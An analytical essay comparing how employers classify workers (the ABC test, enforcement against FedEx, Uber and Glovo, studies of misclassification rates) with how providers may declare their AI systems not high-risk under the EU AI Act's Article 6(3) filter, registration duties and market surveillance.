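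Only four member states wrote the Directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted three (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and found that about half of the other countries were debating legislation. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) tags alongside those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

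The delay matters because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a country has put it into national law, so a courier in one of the 23 late countries can't simply invoke the new presumption against a platform. Some of those countries, including Spain and Belgium, already had presumptions for some platform workers. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports. Unions fear that some countries will use the new legislation to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska.

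### Weighing the facts or presuming the answer

The best argument for weighing many factors is that work varies too much for a short list. A judge who can consider everything is less likely to wrongly classify a driver with two vans and an assistant as an employee. The court took this view in Borello, saying that the decisive facts may differ from case to case. Errors can harm small contractors as well as the hirer, because a firm that fears a lawsuit may stop using them altogether. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby group, welcomed the new federal rule partly because it expects firms to hire sole proprietors with more confidence.

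Supporters of the ABC test reply that an employer can offer workers freedom without making them contractors. In Dynamex, the court pointed out that a company may let its employees choose their hours or decline assignments if it finds that this improves morale or productivity. The court also gave a reason to protect people who would rather be contractors. If workers could choose to give up the minimum wage, firms could favor those who did, and others would have to accept the same terms or lose the work. Those firms could also undercut competitors that followed the law. This argument is strong for low-paid drivers with little bargaining power but less convincing for a well-paid specialist with several clients. AB 5's long list of exemptions suggests that California's legislature recognized this difference.

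Predictability is mostly a reason to use fewer factors, though it is often given as a reason for presumptions. In a 1987 case about farm workers, the federal judge Frank Easterbrook complained that under a balancing test nobody can know where they stand until the litigation is over. Dynamex cited that complaint in favour of the ABC test. The Department of Labor used a similar argument for its two-factor approach, which has no presumption of employment. According to Jackson Lewis, the department's February proposal said the main flaw of the 2024 rule was its lack of guidance on how to balance the factors. Both approaches can therefore offer more certainty, though they would often classify the same worker differently.

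A short test with strict conditions is also harder to avoid by carefully drafting workers' terms. When a dozen facts count, a firm can change the easy ones, for example by asking drivers to buy their own uniforms or by dropping fixed hours, while keeping control of prices and customers. The court in Dynamex gave this as a reason for abandoning the balancing approach. Under the ABC test, the firm would have to change what business it is in or hire people who already have their own businesses.

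Some firms instead dispute how their business is described. A timber company in Maine claimed that cutting trees was outside its usual business because it owned no harvesting equipment, although it bought standing trees and sold the cut timber. The state's highest court rejected the argument. Ride-hailing companies have similarly described themselves as technology firms that don't provide transport. Condition B works well for a pure delivery company like Dynamex, but it's harder to apply to a shop that delivers some of its goods.

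A more basic limitation is that a presumption takes effect only when someone challenges the classification. Davidov (2024), in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem*, argues that in practice employers choose the status that applies to a worker until a court rules otherwise. Workers can't easily predict the result of an uncertain test, face high barriers to bringing a claim, and have little bargaining power. Clearer tests would help, in Davidov's view, but the employer would still choose the label and the worker would still have to sue.

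Davidov proposes that employers should need authorisation before engaging anyone as a contractor. The employer would submit the facts to a state-run AI system, which would predict from past cases whether a court would classify the worker as an employee. The worker would receive the submitted facts and the result and could ask for a new assessment, and either side could still go to court. The prediction wouldn't settle the worker's legal status, but after a refusal the employer couldn't lawfully treat the worker as a contractor unless a court allowed it. The system could be wrong, especially about new forms of work. Davidov also accepts that genuine contractors might lose business in close cases if clients preferred to avoid the risk.

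## What happened when the worker tests were enforced?

Workers and authorities have won some very large payments by enforcing the worker tests, but the cases usually took years, and several companies paid without reclassifying anyone. Most misclassification never reached a court. Estimates of how common it is vary widely, mainly because researchers checked very different groups of employers and counted different things.

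### How common is misclassification?

The last comprehensive American estimate of worker misclassification is for 1984. According to the IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (1993), the tax agency examined that year's employment tax returns from about 3,300 randomly chosen employers and surveyed some of their workers. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996), testimony from Congress's audit agency, reports that about 756,000 of 5.15 million employers (15%) had misclassified 3.4 million employees as contractors, an average of roughly 4.5 each. The government lost an estimated $1.6 billion in tax.

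The sample was random, but it included only employers that had filed payroll tax forms, so it missed firms that paid everyone in cash and never registered. It also left out farms and households. The IRS applied its own reading of the rules, and a court might have disagreed in some cases. Its later estimates of lost tax assume that employers kept complying at the 1984 rate, so they can't show whether the problem grew.

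The most cited estimate is that 10% to 30% of employers misclassify workers. One of its main sources is *Independent Contractors* (de Silva, Millett and colleagues, 2000), a study by the consulting firm Planmatics for the Department of Labor that used audits by state unemployment insurance agencies. Its summary gives a range of approximately 10% to 30% for nine states, but the results for individual states run from about 9% in New Jersey to 42% in Connecticut.

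The states also chose which employers to audit in different ways. Maryland picked all of them at random and found that 20% had misclassified at least one worker. In California, the share was 29% in random audits but 65% after the researchers added targeted audits, which focus on employers or industries the agency already suspects. De Silva and colleagues expected random audits to find less misclassification. California's results fit that pattern, but New Jersey found a share of only 9% even though it chose 70% of its audits through leads, referrals and repeat visits. Differences in state law and in how thorough the audits were probably matter too.

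A random sample can also come from an unusual pool. In the late 1980s, GAO examined whether the forms on which firms report payments to contractors could help identify employers that misclassified workers. IRS officers interviewed 408 employers, chosen at random from a pool of 32,000, and found that 38% might have done so. By March 1989, detailed examinations had confirmed 92 of these cases. According to GAO, they involved 17,347 workers, or about 189 per employer, which made them much bigger than the cases found in the 1984 survey.

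The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Worker Misclassification* (2024) analysed more recent random audits of 1,340 employers' records for 2018. It estimated that 22% had misclassified at least one worker, a higher rate than the auditor had found in 2007. These employers all paid into the state's unemployment insurance programme, so the sample again leaves out most of the cash economy. The auditor says the overall rate is unknown.

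The share of workers who are misclassified is much smaller than the share of employers who misclassify. *Getting Worker Classification Right* (Palagashvili, 2026) points out that the usual figure counts an employer with one misclassified worker out of 20,000 the same as one that misclassifies half its staff. In several random or mostly random state audits, only 1% to 4% of workers were misclassified. Palagashvili works at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, but the Minnesota figures support this estimate. *New report finds misclassification fraud a growing problem in Minnesota* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2024) quotes the auditor's finding that employers who misclassified workers did so for about 12% of their employees in 2018, up from 6% in 2007. If the 22% of employers who misclassified workers were of average size, about 2.6% of all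 employees were misclassified (22% × 12%).

European figures look far higher because they are shares of the self-employed, who are a minority of all workers. Davidov cites an analysis of about 36,000 interviews from 2015, which counted 32% of self-employed people without staff as misclassified. Another 15% were questionable because they showed two of three signs of dependence: having one client, being unable to hire, and being unable to make important business decisions. The researchers relied on survey answers instead of audits.

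| Estimate | How the employers or workers were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IRS, for 1984 | Random, among payroll tax filers | 15% of employers |
| GAO, late 1980s | Random, from a pool of 32,000 employers | 38% of employers, before full examination |
| de Silva and colleagues, for 1998 | Random in some states, partly targeted in others | About 9% to 42% of employers |
| Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, for 2018 | Random, among employers in the insurance programme | 22% of employers |
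| Palagashvili, 2026 | Random or mostly random state audits | 1% to 4% of workers |
| Survey cited by Davidov, for 2015 | Interviews with workers in 28 EU countries | 32% of self-employed people without staff |

These figures don't measure how many employers acted deliberately. About two-thirds of the misclassifying employers in Minnesota had only one or two misclassified workers, and auditors there don't routinely investigate intent. Many of the employers counted in the headline rates probably made small mistakes, while a few large companies can account for many of the misclassified workers.

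### Why misclassification persists

Davidov uses the term "default legal status" for the label that holds until a court rules, and argues from three premises that employers control it.

One problem is that the tests are unclear. An employer with lawyers and many contracts can tolerate uncertainty more easily than a worker who has to decide whether to object. But firms could avoid a precise rule. If anyone who worked at least 20 hours a week for one client counted as an employee, firms could offer 19 hours.

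The second premise is that workers face high barriers to enforcing their rights. They may not know that the label is wrong, may be unable to pay a lawyer, and may worry that future employers will see them as troublemakers. Group lawsuits help less than they do with other labour violations, because status depends on the details of each person's work. A company that loses can also change its arrangements slightly, forcing its workers to start again.

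The third premise is unequal bargaining power. Workers who suspect the contract is wrong may still sign it because the alternative is no job. Together, the three premises explain why a label with no legal force can determine how an employer treats someone for years.

Unemployment insurance offers some evidence for the second premise, because a worker who claims benefits can get an official decision without suing. According to de Silva and colleagues, when Minnesota employers answered a claim by calling the worker a contractor, the state found insured employment in over 86% of cases. In Colorado and Florida, disputed claims led to reclassification about 90% to 95% of the time. People who claim benefits aren't typical of all contractors, but the figures suggest that many workers would win if a decision were easy to get.

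Public enforcement doesn't fill the gap. GAO reports that an IRS programme completed 12,983 employment tax audits from 1988 to 1995, or about 1,600 a year. The programme recommended $830 million in tax and reclassified 527,000 workers. Even if every audit had reached one of the 756,000 misclassifying employers in the 1984 estimate, an employer's chance of being audited would have been about 0.2% a year. At that rate, a penalty would have to be more than 450 times the savings to make misclassification unprofitable on average. The real chance of detection was somewhat higher, because ordinary income tax audits and state agencies found cases too. But Minnesota's Office of the Legislative Auditor found that investigations there sometimes took years, agencies generally didn't share information about offenders, and employers faced limited consequences.

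Davidov expects a presumption of employment to have little effect on employers' choices, because so few cases reach a court. This seems too pessimistic about the ABC test, which also sets stricter conditions for treating a worker as a contractor. But Davidov's main point about the presumption fits most of the enforcement histories below.

### An automated check before work begins

Davidov's remedy is automated authorisation. An employer would answer a fixed list of questions written by labour lawyers, and the system would immediately authorise a contractor arrangement if it predicted with at least 51% certainty that a court would agree. The worker could confidentially request a reassessment at any time. False answers and unauthorised contracts would carry large penalties. Short, one-off jobs, such as a plumber's visit to a shop, could be exempt.

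Davidov expects different effects on three types of employer. An employer that doesn't know the rules would learn what they require. One that uses their vagueness as an excuse could no longer do so after an official refusal. A calculating employer would find it harder to escape detection, because an inspector can check whether an authorisation exists far more easily than whether a worker is really independent.

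The technology is fairly accurate on past cases. In one study that Davidov cites, models predicted Canadian judgments correctly 85% to 93% of the time, and up to 96% when the researchers removed cases with missing information. Accuracy was somewhat lower for California. But these models used facts from court decisions, often after a judge had heard both sides. Under the proposal, the employer would supply the facts, and Davidov expects most workers not to challenge them.

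Even a small error rate could also lead the system to refuse many genuine contractors. Suppose 100 employers apply, 10 of them for workers who are really employees, and the system is right 90% of the time for both groups. It would correctly refuse nine of those 10 applications, but it would also refuse nine of the 90 for genuine contractors, so half of all refusals would be wrong. Davidov replies that most applications would be easier than the disputes that reach court, so the system should make fewer mistakes. That is plausible, but measuring how many fewer would require a trial with ordinary applications.

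Some employers might use the system to learn which answers get them over the 51% line. Davidov accepts this risk and points out that authorisation wouldn't protect an employer from a later lawsuit. If an employer changes the job to match the new answers, it isn't misclassifying anyone, although the worker may not want the change. If it changes only the answers, the authority has a written statement to compare with payments and messages. The system might therefore be more useful for collecting evidence than for predicting judgments.

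### FedEx Ground

FedEx Ground's drivers brought the main cases against the company themselves. A group in California sued in 1999, and a state appeals court confirmed in 2007 that they were employees. Drivers in many other states also sued, and in 2005 the federal courts sent their cases to one judge in Indiana, who ruled mostly for FedEx in 2010.

Appeals courts disagreed, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held that about 2,300 full-time FedEx drivers who worked in California between 2000 and 2007 were employees. Their contracts labeled them independent contractors, but FedEx controlled their uniforms, the look of their trucks and their delivery windows, and gave them enough work to fill 9.5 to 11 hours a day. One judge recalled Abraham Lincoln's riddle, in which calling a dog's tail a leg doesn't make it one. The court applied California's older control-based test, four years before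 the state adopted the ABC test.

In 2015, about ten years after those drivers sued, FedEx agreed to pay them $228 million, or roughly $99,000 each before legal fees. In 2016 it agreed to pay another $240 million to about 12,000 drivers in 20 states, or about $20,000 each. The IRS, the federal tax authority, tentatively proposed in 2007 to charge FedEx $319 million for 2002 alone, but it withdrew the proposal in 2009.

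During the 2010s, FedEx Ground moved from contracts with individual drivers to contracts with small companies that run several routes and employ their own drivers. Drivers under the new system generally have the rights that come with employment, but they may find it harder to recover unpaid wages from a small contractor than from FedEx.

### The Section 530 safe harbour

One obstacle for the IRS was Section 530 of the Revenue Act of 1978, which Congress passed after businesses complained about the agency's attempts to reclassify contractors. This safe harbour protects an employer from employment tax bills even if its classification was wrong. The employer must have had a reasonable basis for the classification, such as a legal precedent, an earlier IRS audit or a common practice in its industry. It must also have reported its payments to the workers and treated similar workers alike.

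Section 530 gave employers broad protection. In the cases GAO reviewed in 1989, it stopped the IRS from charging $7 million of the $17 million in recommended taxes and penalties. Employers usually relied on a previous audit as their defence, even when that audit hadn't looked at classification or had happened more than 20 years earlier. Congress narrowed this defence in 1996, so that newer audits count only if they examined the status of the same or similar workers.

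Section 530 also barred the IRS from issuing regulations to clarify the rules, so the agency couldn't reduce the uncertainty that employers could cite as a reason for protection. The industry practice defence has a similar weakness, because a wrong classification becomes easier to defend if enough competitors make the same choice. The protection doesn't extend to the worker, who the IRS explains is still an employee for tax purposes and still owes the employee's share of social insurance tax.

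There was a case for giving employers some protection. The Treasury admitted in 1991 that under the existing test "reasonable persons may differ as to the correct classification", and an employer that guessed wrong could face a large bill for past years. The reporting condition was also useful. According to GAO, misclassified workers declared 77% of their income when the firm had reported the payments to the IRS and only 29% when it hadn't.

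### Uber, Lyft and arbitration clauses

Drivers sued Uber and Lyft in California in 2013. In 2016 Uber offered up to $100 million to settle claims by about 385,000 drivers in California and Massachusetts, but a federal judge rejected the deal as too low. Most drivers had accepted an arbitration clause in Uber's contracts, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker and usually bars group claims. The US Supreme Court upheld such bars for employees in 2018, and a few months later an appeals court broke up the group case against Uber. In 2019 the company settled with the roughly 13,600 drivers who could still sue together for $20 million, about $1,500 each before legal fees. Lyft had settled its case for $27 million in 2017. Both companies continued to classify drivers as contractors.

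Arbitration was still expensive for Uber. Tens of thousands of drivers filed or threatened individual claims, and in May 2019 Uber said it expected to pay between $146 million and $170 million to settle most of them. An arbitration clause can protect a company when each worker has too little at stake to bring a claim, but it works less well once lawyers organise thousands of claims at once.

These clauses did not bind public authorities, which had never signed them. New Jersey's labour department audited Uber and in 2019 demanded about $650 million in unemployment and disability insurance contributions and interest. Uber paid $100 million in 2022 and continued to classify its drivers as contractors. States have their own financial reasons to bring such cases. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports stronger labour protections, estimates that misclassification can cost social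 insurance systems up to roughly 30% of the revenue from each affected worker.

Massachusetts sued Uber and Lyft in July 2020. The case went to trial in May 2024, and the companies settled the next month for $175 million ($148 million from Uber and $27 million from Lyft). They also agreed to pay drivers at least $32.50 for each hour spent travelling to passengers and carrying them, and to provide paid sick leave. The drivers remained contractors, and the court never ruled on their status.

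### AB 5's exemptions and Proposition 22

California came closer to changing the drivers' status. AB 5, the law that extended the ABC test in January 2020, let the state's attorney general and some city attorneys seek court orders against misclassification. They sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020, and in August a judge ordered the companies to stop classifying drivers as contractors. The companies threatened to suspend service in the state, but an appeals court put the order on hold and then upheld it in October.

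Less than two weeks later, voters passed Proposition 22, which made app-based drivers contractors if the companies met certain conditions. Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, and the measure won almost 59% of the vote. It guarantees drivers at least 120% of the minimum wage for the time between accepting a trip and finishing it, plus money for expenses and, for those who work enough hours, health insurance. It doesn't guarantee pay for time spent waiting for a request.

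A union and several drivers challenged Proposition 22 in 2021, and a trial judge declared it unconstitutional. An appeals court largely reversed that decision in 2023, and California's highest court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024. The state constitution gives the legislature power over workers' compensation, and the highest court held only that voters could use this power too. It didn't decide whether the drivers would be employees under the ABC test. Proposition 22 left open the state's claims for earlier years, and in 2023 an appeals court refused to send those claims to arbitration.

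Other groups won exemptions from the legislature. AB 5 originally exempted freelance writers and photographers only if they made no more than 35 submissions a year to each client. After protests from people who said they were losing work, lawmakers removed that limit in September 2020 and added exemptions for musicians, translators and others. Some of these changes corrected mistakes, since a freelance writer with many clients is hard to see as anyone's employee. But each exemption also moved the argument from the facts of the work to the wording of a list, which well-funded or well-organised groups were better placed to influence.

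De Silva and colleagues reported that specialised accountants and lawyers were already advising employers on how to convert employees into contractors. In every state in their study, such firms had also asked the legislature to exempt occupations in which auditors often found misclassification. Successful enforcement can therefore give an industry more reason to seek a change in the law.

### Spain's rider law and Glovo

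A delivery rider in Madrid sued the food delivery company Glovo and lost twice before Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2020 that the rider was an employee. The court found that Glovo organised the service and wasn't merely an intermediary between restaurants, customers and riders. The government then agreed a law with unions and employers' groups. Since August 2021, this "rider law" has presumed that people who deliver goods for a platform are employees if the platform manages the work through an algorithm.

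Companies reacted differently. Deliveroo left Spain in November 2021, and Just Eat used employed riders. Glovo hired some riders as employees but kept most self-employed under a revised model that gave them more freedom over when to work and some influence on prices. It argued that the change took these riders outside the presumption of employment.

The labour inspectorate disagreed and in September 2022 demanded about €79 million from Glovo in fines and unpaid social insurance contributions, in a case covering more than 10,000 riders. In January 2023 it demanded about €57 million more over riders in Madrid. Glovo appealed and kept using self-employed riders. Meanwhile, parliament changed the criminal code so that employers who impose false self-employment could go to prison in some circumstances, and prosecutors in Barcelona opened a case against Glovo's founder.

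On 2 December 2024, the day before its founder was due to testify in the criminal case, Glovo announced that it would employ its riders in Spain. Its parent company, Delivery Hero, expected the change to reduce its 2025 profits by about €100 million. Glovo completed the switch in July 2025, almost five years after the Supreme Court ruling and four years after the presumption took effect. The timing suggests that the criminal case mattered, but the unpaid contributions and fines were also growing, so it's hard to say which pressure was decisive.

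### Did the ABC test cost jobs?

Critics of strict worker tests say that firms respond by cutting work instead of hiring contractors as employees. The best-known studies that support this view are by Palagashvili and colleagues. They use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one place with the change in similar places that didn't adopt the law:

effect = (change in California) − (change in comparison states)

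Their study of AB 5 used a large household survey to compare California with states that had kept their older tests. In occupations that AB 5 didn't exempt, self-employment fell by 10.5% on average and total employment by 4.4%. The researchers found no robust evidence that ordinary employment rose. They suggest that some firms hired only a few of their contractors, and others stopped working with Californians or closed.

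The method works only if California and the other states would have followed parallel trends without AB 5. The Department of Labor, which cited the study in its 2026 proposal for a new federal rule, noted that the trends weren't parallel even before the law took effect, which the study also reports. AB 5 also took effect about two months before the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted the labour market, and California's pandemic restrictions differed from those of other states. This makes it difficult to separate the law's effects from the pandemic's.

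The size of the result is another reason for caution. For a 10.5% fall in self-employment to explain the whole 4.4% fall in total employment, about 42% of workers in the affected occupations would have had to be self-employed. Nationally, the share is about one in ten. Much of the measured loss must therefore have been in ordinary jobs, which AB 5 didn't directly regulate. Some firms may have cut employees along with contractors, but some other difference between California and the comparison states could produce the same pattern.

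In a second study, Palagashvili looked at several states that adopted ABC tests at different times and reported that ordinary employment fell by 4.73%, self-employment by 6.43% and total employment by 4.79%. Because the study covers several states, one unusual year in California is less likely to distort its results. But these effects are very large for a classification rule, given that US payrolls shrank by about 6% in the recession that began in 2007. States that adopt such tests may also differ from other states in ways that affect jobs.

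Another weakness of household surveys is that two people in the same arrangement may describe their status differently, as de Silva and colleagues point out. A misclassified courier who already answered "employee" wouldn't appear as a new employee after reclassification. The studies also measure the number of jobs, not their quality, so they don't show whether people who kept their work gained sick pay or overtime.

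The Department of Labor used the AB 5 study to support its assumption that a looser federal test would mostly bring new people into contracting instead of turning existing employees into contractors. The department projected 250,000 to 750,000 new contracting relationships and about $87 billion in extra earnings over ten years. Palagashvili accepts that these figures show only an order of magnitude, but considers the direction of the effect well supported. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect that some contractors lose work under a strict test, especially those with small or occasional projects, but it doesn't establish that the losses are as large as these studies suggest.

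## When can a provider declare its own system not high-risk?

Under the EU AI Act, a provider can declare a system not high-risk even if its use is listed in Annex III, as long as the system plays only a minor part in that use and doesn't profile people. The declaration stands until someone challenges it, as does an employer's classification of a worker.

### From the list to the filter

The provider first checks whether the intended purpose of its system matches a use in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It includes only particular uses within each area, so a system can belong to an area without matching a listed use. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give the example of a tool that only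 flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements. Recruiters use it, but it doesn't recruit or select anyone, so it falls outside the listed use.

If the use is on the list, the system is high-risk by default, and the provider can try the Article 6(3) filter. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the filter exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. A system has to meet only one of four conditions:

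- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task. A school might use AI to sort applications by the grade each child is applying for.
- (b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing a text that an official has drafted.
- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. One example is a tool that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading.
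- (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment. It might show a benefits officer which legal provisions apply, without analysing the claimant's case.

In its draft, the Commission interprets these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A tool doesn't "improve" a human's work if it proposes a substantially different solution. A tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does more than a procedural task, because the labels involve judgement. A tool that writes job descriptions can pass the filter if a recruiter defines the qualifications, but not if the AI decides which qualifications the job requires, since those requirements affect who gets the job.

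The Commission also says that no separate risk assessment is needed beyond the four conditions. This conflicts with the reading in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, which requires an assessment of the concrete probability of significant harm. If the Commission's view prevails, a provider will gain little from choosing a low estimate of that probability. It will have to defend its description of the system's task, which an inspector can compare with the system's output. The words "narrow" and "preparatory" still leave room for argument.

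### The profiling rule

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Predicting how well people would do a job is profiling, but grouping them by age or height isn't necessarily.

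Profiling keeps a system high-risk even if the person profiled is not the one the decision is about. The Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and, to do so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might meet condition (c), but it profiles the recruiters, so it stays high-risk. A similar tool that uses only anonymised records of past hiring can pass the filter.

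This rule may catch more hiring software than the narrow reading of the conditions does, because almost any score for an applicant evaluates a person. But the draft doesn't apply the rule consistently. One of its examples of an exempt system analyses a student's keystrokes and mouse movements after a supervisor suspects cheating in an online exam, and reports whether the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving a completed human activity and doesn't mention profiling, although the system seems to use personal data to evaluate the student's behaviour. A provider of monitoring software could cite the example in its favour unless the Commission removes it from the final version.

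### Documentation, registration and review

Under the Commission's draft, a provider's written assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why its use is on the Annex III list, state which condition it meets and why, and explain why it doesn't profile anyone.

Under Article 49(2), the provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database before the sale. Most of the database is public, but entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section.

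Under Article 80 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if the authority has "sufficient reason" to think that the provider wrongly used the filter. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline. It also informs the Commission and other member states if people use the system outside the authority's country. The provider must correct every affected system it has sold in the EU. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

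The separate fine in Article 80(7), for misclassifying a system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, is harder to impose. An authority has to prove that the classification was wrong and that the provider chose it to avoid those requirements. Proving that the provider saved money isn't enough, because wrongly classifying a system as not high-risk always saves money. Useful evidence might include an earlier draft that called the system high-risk, or a feature that the provider showed to customers but left out of its assessment. Worker classification cases are easier in this respect, because a court can find that a driver is an employee without asking why the firm classified the driver differently.

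It is less clear whether an authority could fine a careless provider under another provision, and a court may eventually have to decide. A system that was high-risk all along should have met the high-risk requirements, and Article 99 allows fines for breaching providers' duties. But if authorities could always fine providers this way, Article 80(7) would have little purpose.

Article 80 is also limited to providers that rely on the filter, and who therefore accept that their system's use is on the list. A provider that claims its system was never on the list has no assessment to document under Article 6(4) and nothing to register. This leaves fewer records than using the filter, so a provider that wants to avoid attention has a reason to make that claim instead. An authority could still investigate under its general powers, but it would first have to find the product.

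None of this has been tried in practice, because the rules for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them, also exempts most systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 may therefore not need the filter until it significantly redesigns the tool. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

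### The dispute over registration

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to abolish the registration requirement for exempted systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the negotiations by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the Council and Parliament both restored it. The argument for abolishing it was that companies with harmless products shouldn't bear the cost of filing an entry about a regime that doesn't apply to them. But without registration, an authority would have to learn of a system by some other means before it could ask for the provider's assessment.

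The final regulation, signed on 8 July 2026, was a compromise. In recital 22, the Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they reduced the information that providers have to enter. Section B of Annex VIII originally had nine items. Seven remain:

- the provider's name and contact details;
- the details of anyone who files the entry on its behalf;
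- the details of its authorised representative, if it has one;
- the system's trade name and other identifying references;
- its intended purpose;
- the Article 6(3) condition on which the provider relies;
- whether the system is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled.

The regulation deleted point 7 (a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk) and point 9 (a list of the member states where the system is or was available).

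The deletions save providers very little work. They still have to write the full assessment, from which they could have copied a summary in a few minutes, and they presumably know where they sell their products. The loss to everyone else is larger. A journalist or trade union can now see that a provider claims its hiring tool is "preparatory" but not why. An authority in Portugal can no longer use the entries to find the exempted systems sold there, even though Article 80(8) directs authorities to the database when they decide what to check. Authorities can still request any provider's full assessment, but they have less information for choosing which ones to request.

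The old summary could have helped inspectors even if it was not very informative. A provider could have written two vague sentences to hide a weak argument, but an inspector can use vague entries to choose which providers to question, and a false entry would have been useful evidence of intent under Article 80(7).

### How functional are the draft guidelines?

Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. It published drafts on 19 May, and the consultation closed on 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that adoption was due by the end of 2026. No final version appears to be out as of early December, so the details may still change.

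The final guidelines won't be binding, but they will probably still carry weight, because Article 80 requires authorities to evaluate a provider's classification on the basis of the four conditions "and the Commission guidelines". A provider that departs from the guidelines will need a good reason.

Under the draft, classification depends on more than the provider's label. For example, a company can't rely on terms of service that forbid hiring uses if its website features a retailer that used the company's AI assistant to shortlist staff. The Commission expects a provider that wants to exclude a use to do so clearly and concretely in all its materials, including contracts, advertising and technical documentation.

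When a provider splits a product into modules, the Commission also treats them as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone, even if some of them would pass the filter alone. This includes AI agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed results into the decision. The California court in Borello reasoned similarly when it refused to let a business escape its duties by dividing the work into small steps.

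Under the draft, adding a person who signs off on each result also doesn't change a system's tier, because the system's purpose stays the same. In one example, software sorts job applicants into low, medium and high risk after background checks. A human formally reviews the results, but in practice the software's output heavily influences who advances, so the system is high-risk. For systems that manage staff, the Commission says "decision" should be interpreted by substance rather than form, and includes cases where a manager formally decides but relies heavily on the AI.

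In all these respects, the draft resembles a functional test. But it looks mainly at what a system does within its stated use, and much less at what that use is. The Commission calls the intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system is on the list. The provider assesses that purpose before the sale, whether or not anyone is using the system yet. Capability alone doesn't put a system on the list either. A tool that compares tender offers isn't a recruitment system just because it could also assess a self-employed bidder, provided that in practice it doesn't select or exclude the person instead of the offer.

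Suppose a provider consistently describes its product as a filing tool, including in its advertising, and half its customers then use it to reject applicants. Under the draft, the provider's classification could well stand. Customers that changed the product's purpose would take on the provider's duties, but many small employers probably wouldn't know that. In Uber v Aslam, the UK Supreme Court refused to start from the company's contracts. An authority that follows the draft does start from the provider's documents and looks for contradictions, so it is most likely to catch providers that describe their products carelessly.

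Lawmakers went further in relying on the provider's judgement for AI in regulated products. Recital 7 of the Parliament and Council regulation says that the provider determines whether its system is meant to have a safety function. The exception for systems whose failure would endanger people limits this discretion.

### A CV tool sold as "preparatory"

Suppose a company sells software that sorts CVs for employers and describes it as preparing applications for human review. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the company relies on condition (d), the one for preparatory tasks. Whether it can do so depends on what the software does to the CVs:

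| What the tool does | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts schools, employers and dates into a database that recruiters can search | Not high-risk | It organises information without judging it |
| Converts foreign degrees into standard categories | Not high-risk | The categories carry no evaluation |
| Labels each applicant a "strong" or "weak" match | High-risk | It evaluates applicants, and probably profiles them |
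| Lists applicants by predicted fit but hides the scores | High-risk | The order has the same effect as a score |
| Sends extracted data to a separate ranking module | High-risk | The linked modules count as one system |

The Commission uses the database in the first row as an example of an exempt system. The draft describes the database's work as a narrow procedural task, which falls under condition (a), but cites condition (d). The error matters a little because the provider has to state in the register which condition it relies on.

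Search is the hardest feature to classify. Recital 53 of the Act counts indexing and searching as preparatory, and recruiters can search the exempt database. But the Commission treats another tool as high-risk because it takes a recruiter's criteria, finds matching profiles online and in CV databases, and produces a shortlist. A search box that finds every CV containing "forklift" is close to the exempt database, while one that interprets "reliable warehouse worker" and puts the best matches first is much closer to the shortlisting tool. If 800 people apply and recruiters open only the first 40 results, the ranking excludes 95% of the applicants.

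Suppose the company sells the version that lists applicants by predicted fit. In its assessment, the company claims that the software prepares files, that recruiters make every decision, and that the software doesn't profile anyone because it shows no scores. The public entry gives the product's name, its purpose ("prepares applications for review"), condition (d), and that the product is on the market. The entry doesn't mention the order of the list. An authority would become suspicious only after a complaint, a tip from a former employee or a look at the product itself.

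Once it did, proving the misclassification should be fairly easy. An inspector could enter two CVs that differ only in work experience, see whether the software ranks them differently, and compare the result with the company's sales presentation. The argument about human decisions would fail because recruiters rely on the list. Hiding the scores wouldn't help, since the software still has to evaluate applicants to rank them.

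Proving the purpose would be harder. The company could say that it thought the ordering was a kind of search, which the recital makes plausible. Without an email or a witness, the authority might only be able to order the company to comply. In the simple deterrence model, the fine F would then be zero, and the company would have postponed its compliance costs until someone checked. Purpose would be much easier to prove if the company had switched off the ranking for the inspection, or had told customers that it used the word "preparatory" only for the regulator.

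### What happens when firms classify themselves

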